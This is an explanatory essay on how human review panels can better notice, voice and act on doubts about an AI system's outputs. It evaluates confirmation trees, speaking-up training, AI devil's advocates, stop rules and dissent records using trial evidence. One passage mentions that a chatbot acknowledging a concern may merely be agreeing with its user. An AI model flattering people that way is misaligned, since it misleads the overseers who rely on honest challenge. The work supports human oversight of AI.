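Some remedies help reviewers notice an AI's error, some help them voice a doubt, and others make a voiced doubt harder to ignore. A remedy aimed at the wrong step achieves little. Better training in spotting errors, for instance, would not have fixed the quiet panel in the earlier model. Hospital researchers have run randomised trials of speaking-up training, but the errors in those trials were made by people rather than an AI. Several remedies that look cheap and easy are supported mainly by theory.

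| Remedy | Main step | Evidence with AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers judge the case before seeing the AI's answer | Noticing | A large reanalysis of past judgments, and small team experiments |
| Speaking-up training and fixed phrases | Voicing | Only proposed |
| A human or AI devil's advocate | Voicing and uptake | An experiment with groups that received AI advice |
| The most junior member speaks first | Voicing | Only proposed |
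| Any member can stop the decision | Uptake | In use in breast screening, without a comparison group |
| The record shows each member's view | Uptake | Only proposed |

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

If a reviewer writes down a verdict before seeing the AI's answer, the answer cannot influence that verdict. The written verdict also reveals any disagreement that the reviewer might never have mentioned. The experiments with student teams were too small to show whether a panel should discuss a case before or after seeing the AI's answer, but a much larger analysis covers individual judgments.

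In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person judges the case independently, and that person's answer is final.

The researchers simulated this procedure on ten existing datasets instead of running it live. The datasets held more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The researchers paired people who had judged the same case without AI advice and worked out what the procedure would have decided. They compared the results with the final answers of people who had received the AI's advice and decided alone.

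The confirmation tree was more accurate than the other approach in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The AI was right 77% of the time, and the two approaches handled its right and wrong answers very differently.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person who received advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right: final answer followed it | 34% | 71% |
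| AI was wrong: final answer rejected it | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own first answer, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. The second person in the tree had no earlier answer to defend, but tended to have difficulty with the same cases as the AI.

Oversight panels exist mainly to catch the AI's errors, and the tree did worse on those cases (bottom row). Its final answers were right 11.9 percentage points less often than those of advised people when the AI was wrong, but 10.4 points more often when the AI was right. For an AI that gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, the same differences would mean about six more missed errors and 99 fewer mistaken overrides. The tree would then be the better choice unless a missed error did more than about 17 times as much harm as a mistaken override. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably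 treat such an accurate AI differently.

The comparison also favours the tree because the tree had a second person available and the advised people did not. Some of its advantage may come from the extra person rather than from keeping judgments independent. It would be fairer to compare the tree with two people who had both seen the AI's advice.

Berger and colleagues' estimates imply that when the AI was wrong, people who never saw its answer were right about 5 percentage points more often than people who did. When the AI was right, they were right about 5.5 points less often. Permanently hiding the answer from a lone reviewer would therefore catch two or three more of the 50 errors but add about 52 mistaken overrides. The benefit of having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer depends heavily on what happens after a disagreement.

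The tree added considerable work, requiring a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Arbitrations also rose in the London screening study, though the AI reduced the number of human readings.

Berger and colleagues suggest giving the second position to senior staff, since most cases never reach it. When the first person was among the least accurate third and the second among the most accurate third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points. With a weak second person, it did slightly worse than AI advice. But the study grouped people by measured accuracy, not rank, so an organisation would need performance records to choose well.

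In the lung case, this procedure would spare the trainee from contradicting anyone. Because his written verdict differed from the AI's, the case would automatically go to another doctor. But if that doctor saw only the recent scan, she might make the same mistake as the AI. She would also need to see the trainee's evidence, ideally without his conclusion.

### The two-challenge rule and other fixed phrases

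Most attempts to help people voice doubts teach them what to say. *TeamSTEPPS*, a US teamwork training programme for healthcare, includes a two-challenge rule. *Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient*, a training exercise for anaesthesia residents, describes how the rule works. A team member first states the concern, the problem and a solution, firmly and respectfully. If colleagues ignore this, the team member repeats it and makes sure that the person being challenged acknowledges hearing it. If that also fails, the team member uses stronger language or calls someone higher up.

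The stronger language often follows the acronym CUS, for "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". In theory, fixed phrases spare a junior from having to invent a polite way to disagree on the spot, and a senior who knows the phrases should recognise them as a warning. The rule also makes a second attempt a duty, so persisting seems less disrespectful. It could have helped the participants in St.Pierre's simulation who raised a problem once and then dropped it, but not the much larger number who said nothing.

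### What happens when researchers test the training

*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reports that Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) found that anaesthetists spoke up more in simulations after a workshop on techniques for doing so. However, participants had been told to expect chances to practise speaking up, which strongly hinted that they should. The researchers had expected even higher scores for that reason.

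A workshop on speaking up showed no clear benefit in a randomised trial with experienced doctors. Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, tested 71 practising anaesthetists from five institutions in Boston. Thirty-five attended the 50-minute workshop before a simulated operation and 36 attended it afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a circulating nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each created a problem that the participant needed to challenge. The two groups did not differ significantly in their responses to any of the three problems.

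The review reports that only 25% of the participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthetist. With groups of this size, the trial could reliably detect only a large improvement, such as a rise from 25% to about 57%. It therefore rules out a dramatic effect of the workshop, but a smaller, useful effect is still possible.

Participants in both studies were less likely to challenge the circulating nurse than to challenge others, although the nurse did not outrank them. O'Donovan and McAuliffe think this suggests a lack of appreciation for the nurse's role. Whatever the reason, training that addresses only fear of superiors will miss other causes of silence.

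The anaesthetists' own explanations are consistent with this. The hurdles they mentioned most often included uncertainty about the issue, respect for the other person's experience, and the repercussions they expected. They also said that a set phrase or framework helps, although the workshop that taught one made no measurable difference. They described knowing the other person as both a hurdle and a help.

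Results for nurses are also mixed. *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment* (Oner, Fisher and Atallah, 2018) reports a randomised trial in which training maternity nurses in assertiveness, CUS and the two-challenge rule made no difference to their speaking-up scores. But *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) reviewed 11 studies and found that training significantly improved nurses' behaviour, though not their attitudes or confidence. The pooled improvement over untrained groups was 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.03), so the true average effect could be slight or large.

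Nurses in the pooled studies spoke up about 38% of errors before training and 78% afterwards, though part of that rise may come from taking a similar test twice. Training can also improve attitudes without improving behaviour. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a programme in which interns watched videos of senior doctors recalling times they had struggled to be assertive. The interns' attitudes to speaking up to seniors improved, but their behaviour in a practical test did not. Better questionnaire answers after a training day are therefore poor evidence that a panel's junior members will object.

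### Silent students who had not seen the error

The Canadian trial *A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* followed respiratory therapy students for several months. All of them learned about CUS in class, and half also completed an online simulation in which they had to use it to persuade a doctor. The first test reused the breathing-tube scene from Violato's experiment. To succeed, a student had to challenge the doctor directly three times.

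Eighteen of the 23 students with the extra practice succeeded (78%), compared with 19 of the other 27 (70%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. About six months after the online simulation, 34 students took a second test, in which a doctor broke sterility rules. The success rate was 56% in both groups, and only three students used any part of CUS, which suggests that people soon stop using fixed phrases. The trial compared more training with less, so it does not show that the classroom teaching was useless.

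The difference in success rates between the two schools was much larger than the effect of the extra practice. In the first test, 19 of 20 students succeeded at one school and 18 of 30 at the other. Staff at the more successful school said that one instructor deliberately taught students to challenge authority from the start of the programme. This explanation is informal and was given after the fact, and the schools may differ in other ways. Still, years of coaching could plausibly have a larger effect than a single exercise.

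The second test also showed why training people to speak up can fail. The doctor put a sterile line on an unsterile pad and later retrieved it from a rubbish bin. Some students looked straight at him as he did this but said nothing. In the discussion afterwards, they could explain why it was wrong but insisted that they had not noticed it. They had been busy checking a ventilator, so learning a phrase for raising objections would not have helped them. An observer who counted only objections would have mistaken their inattention for deference.

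### Applying the two-challenge rule to an AI

*The AI Colleague* (Yuh, Cho and Lee, 2026) proposes a teaching programme that would extend this kind of training to AI outputs, so that questioning an algorithm becomes as routine as questioning a senior colleague's plan. It does not report a trial of the programme.

The rule needs some adjustment here because a risk score cannot acknowledge a concern, and a chatbot that acknowledges one may only be agreeing with its user. Both challenges therefore have to go to a person who can override the AI. In the lung case, the trainee should tell the head of department twice that the AI never received the older scan, and go to someone else if the head still doesn't respond.

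Training took under an hour per person in the Boston trial. These simulations, like the earlier ones, contain only real errors, so it is unknown how many mistaken overrides training would add. The model gives a rough estimate. If training raised the share of doubts that the quiet panel's members voice from 40% to 60%, and the panel still acted on half of those voiced, it would catch 19 of 50 errors instead of 14, but it would also make 42 mistaken overrides instead of 28.

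### Staged dissent

A devil's advocate argues against the favoured option whether or not they believe the argument. The role is meant to ensure that someone always raises objections and to make a real dissenter feel less exposed.

Critics object that people can tell when dissent is staged. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists perceived inauthenticity and damage to the advocate's standing among the known drawbacks of using a devil's advocate. Colleagues who know that the advocate would have objected to anything have less reason to take the objection seriously than if a sceptic had reached it independently.

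This discounting is partly rational. An advocate who objects to every output objects to the 950 correct ones as well as the 50 wrong ones, so only the content of an objection can help the panel tell whether the AI has erred. If such an advocate persuaded the panel in 30% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 5% of those where it was right, the panel would correct 15 errors and wrongly override about 48 correct outputs.

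An appointed advocate may also lack the fact that matters, because a sincere dissenter often has a reason that the others don't know about. In the lung case, someone told to argue for a biopsy could say that scans sometimes mislead, but only the trainee knows about the older scan.

An AI can play devil's advocate without risking its standing in the group. In a later experiment, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues randomly varied whether a language model challenged the AI's recommendation or the group's majority opinion. They found some evidence that challenging the AI's recommendation helped groups rely on it more appropriately, without adding much to people's workload. Challenging the recommendation is also more relevant to an oversight panel, because the majority may already disagree with the AI. The groups had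 no ranks, so the experiment did not test whether rank changes the effect.

### An AI that argues for the junior

The Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues tested AI devil's advocates in groups with ranks. Each of the 24 groups had three seniors and one junior, and held one 20-minute discussion without AI and another with it. In 12 groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages, usually as gentle questions. In the other 12, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this feature.

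The private channel made juniors feel less safe, although the researchers had expected it to make them feel safer. The table shows how juniors' ratings on seven-point scales differed from those in discussions without AI.

| Junior's rating | AI wrote its own counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | −0.01 (not significant) | −1.40 |
| Feeling marginalised | −0.53 | +0.96 |
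| Satisfaction with the decision | +1.17 | −0.63 |
| Overall experience of the process | +0.89 | −1.08 |
| Sense of influence | +0.43 (not significant) | −1.24 |

Interviews suggest why the relay backfired. Every message carried a label showing whether it came from a senior, the junior or the AI, and some seniors gave the AI's messages little weight. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This did the junior no harm when the AI wrote its own arguments, but when it relayed the junior's argument under the AI label, the junior watched colleagues ignore it. Juniors also had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait for its next turn, and they reported more time pressure.

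Lee and colleagues present weak evidence for their claim that the relay increased participation. Juniors sent no more messages than before. They typed about 130 more characters, on a base of roughly 560, but this increase was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The effects on ratings are large, but only 12 juniors tried each version. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a benefit from the AI's own counterarguments, with higher satisfaction in 12 groups doing the same kinds of task. Both papers may describe the same 12 groups, so the earlier one may not be independent support.

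The experiment measured how satisfied participants were with the outcome and how feasible it seemed, but not decision quality. Seniors usually got their way with or without the AI, so the AI seems to have changed how juniors felt more than what groups decided. This could be harmful on an oversight panel, because a junior who feels heard may stop pressing a correct objection that nobody has acted on.

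These groups also had no AI recommendation to review. On a panel that did, seniors might wonder why they should heed one machine when it contradicts another. In a real workplace, everyone would probably know about the private channel, so the seniors in a group with one junior could easily guess who was behind an objection. They might then take it more seriously, but the junior would lose the protection the channel was meant to provide.

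Still, a junior in the experiment said that the AI's disagreement made them feel less like the only one who stood out, and this finding deserves a test on real panels. An AI that asks "what evidence would change this decision?" before the panel accepts an output could give the trainee an opening to supply that evidence. Lee and colleagues also suggest requiring a short reply from each member before the group can close the discussion, so that nobody can ignore the question.

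### Letting the most junior member speak first

A trainee cannot defer to the head of department's opinion if the head speaks last. Bikhchandani and colleagues' model of cascades supports this order, at least where senior reviewers are more accurate.

None of the trials above varied the speaking order, so the size of any benefit is a guess. Even if juniors speak first, the panel will already have seen the AI's output if it is on the screen. Speaking first may also frighten some juniors more, because they can't match their tone to the mood of the room and may contradict the head of department without knowing it.

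Having all members write down their verdicts and reveal them at once avoids this problem and protects everyone from each other's influence. Speaking order therefore matters most for panels that decide too quickly to write anything down. Having juniors speak first takes no extra time, but a junior's unfounded doubt could sway later speakers, just as a senior's unfounded confidence can. This is less likely if the junior describes what they saw before giving a verdict.

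### A stop rule that any member can trigger

A stop rule lets one member halt a decision without persuading the others. The training sequence that includes CUS has a version of this rule, the phrase "Stop the line!" The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches works similarly.

Breast screening programmes already use a mild form of stop rule with AI outputs, because one reader's flag is enough to send a case to discussion. In the Stockholm trial, flags raised by one radiologist alone led to 1,858 discussions, nine cancer diagnoses and 254 recalls that were, as far as anyone knows, mistaken overrides of the AI. The trial had no group without the rule, so it cannot show how many of the nine cancers would otherwise have gone unnoticed until later.

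The effect of a stop depends greatly on whether it rejects the AI's output or only sends it for another look. Suppose each of the three members of the quiet panel could send a case to an arbitrator. If they still voiced only 40% of their doubts, they would stop 24 of the 50 wrong outputs and 56 of the 950 right ones. At ten minutes each, these 80 reviews would take just over 13 hours per 1,000 cases. An arbitrator who upheld 90% of the sound objections and 30% of the mistaken ones would correct 22 errors and make 17 mistaken overrides. Without this rule, the same panel corrects 14 errors and makes 28 mistaken overrides.

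The rule would still not get silent members to voice their doubts. Even if the arbitrator upheld every sound objection, this panel would correct slightly fewer errors than one reviewer with full authority. If members voiced 90% of their doubts, they would stop 42 wrong outputs and 123 right ones, and the reviews would take about 27 hours. After months of this, an arbitrator might start dismissing cases as quickly as some senior readers in Aberdeen did, and managers might start asking which members keep stopping outputs.

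Staff also need to know whom to call. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* describes a hospital project that gave nursing teams a simple chart for taking a concern higher. The project team argue that training in communication skills is not enough, and their survey suggests that the chart helped. However, the survey was voluntary, and staff who liked the chart may have been more willing to reply. The team also found that some frontline staff may remain reluctant to come forward even in hospitals that take a strong stance against retaliation.

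### Recording dissent

A panel can record each member's view as well as the final decision. A head of department who overrules a trainee would then know that someone might later read the trainee's reasons, and might consider them more carefully. The experiment on monitoring automation did not involve dissent, but participants loafed less when they expected individual feedback, so a record might also encourage reviewers to look harder.

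Yuh and colleagues want teams to document and justify their decisions, including when they depart from an AI's output. Asking for one line of reasons in every case, not only when the team disagrees with the AI, would avoid making agreement the easier choice. If each member of a three-person panel took half a minute to write that line, 1,000 cases would take 25 hours of staff time.

Recording dissent may also change what people are willing to say. A reviewer could note a vague doubt in every file to avoid future blame, without arguing for it in the meeting. A senior reviewer who fears that a lawyer will find the trainee's note might discourage the trainee from writing it, or might give in to a weak objection, which would lead to more mistaken overrides. A panel could reduce vague, defensive notes by asking for a specific reason and a rough probability, and then comparing those probabilities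 with the patients' outcomes.
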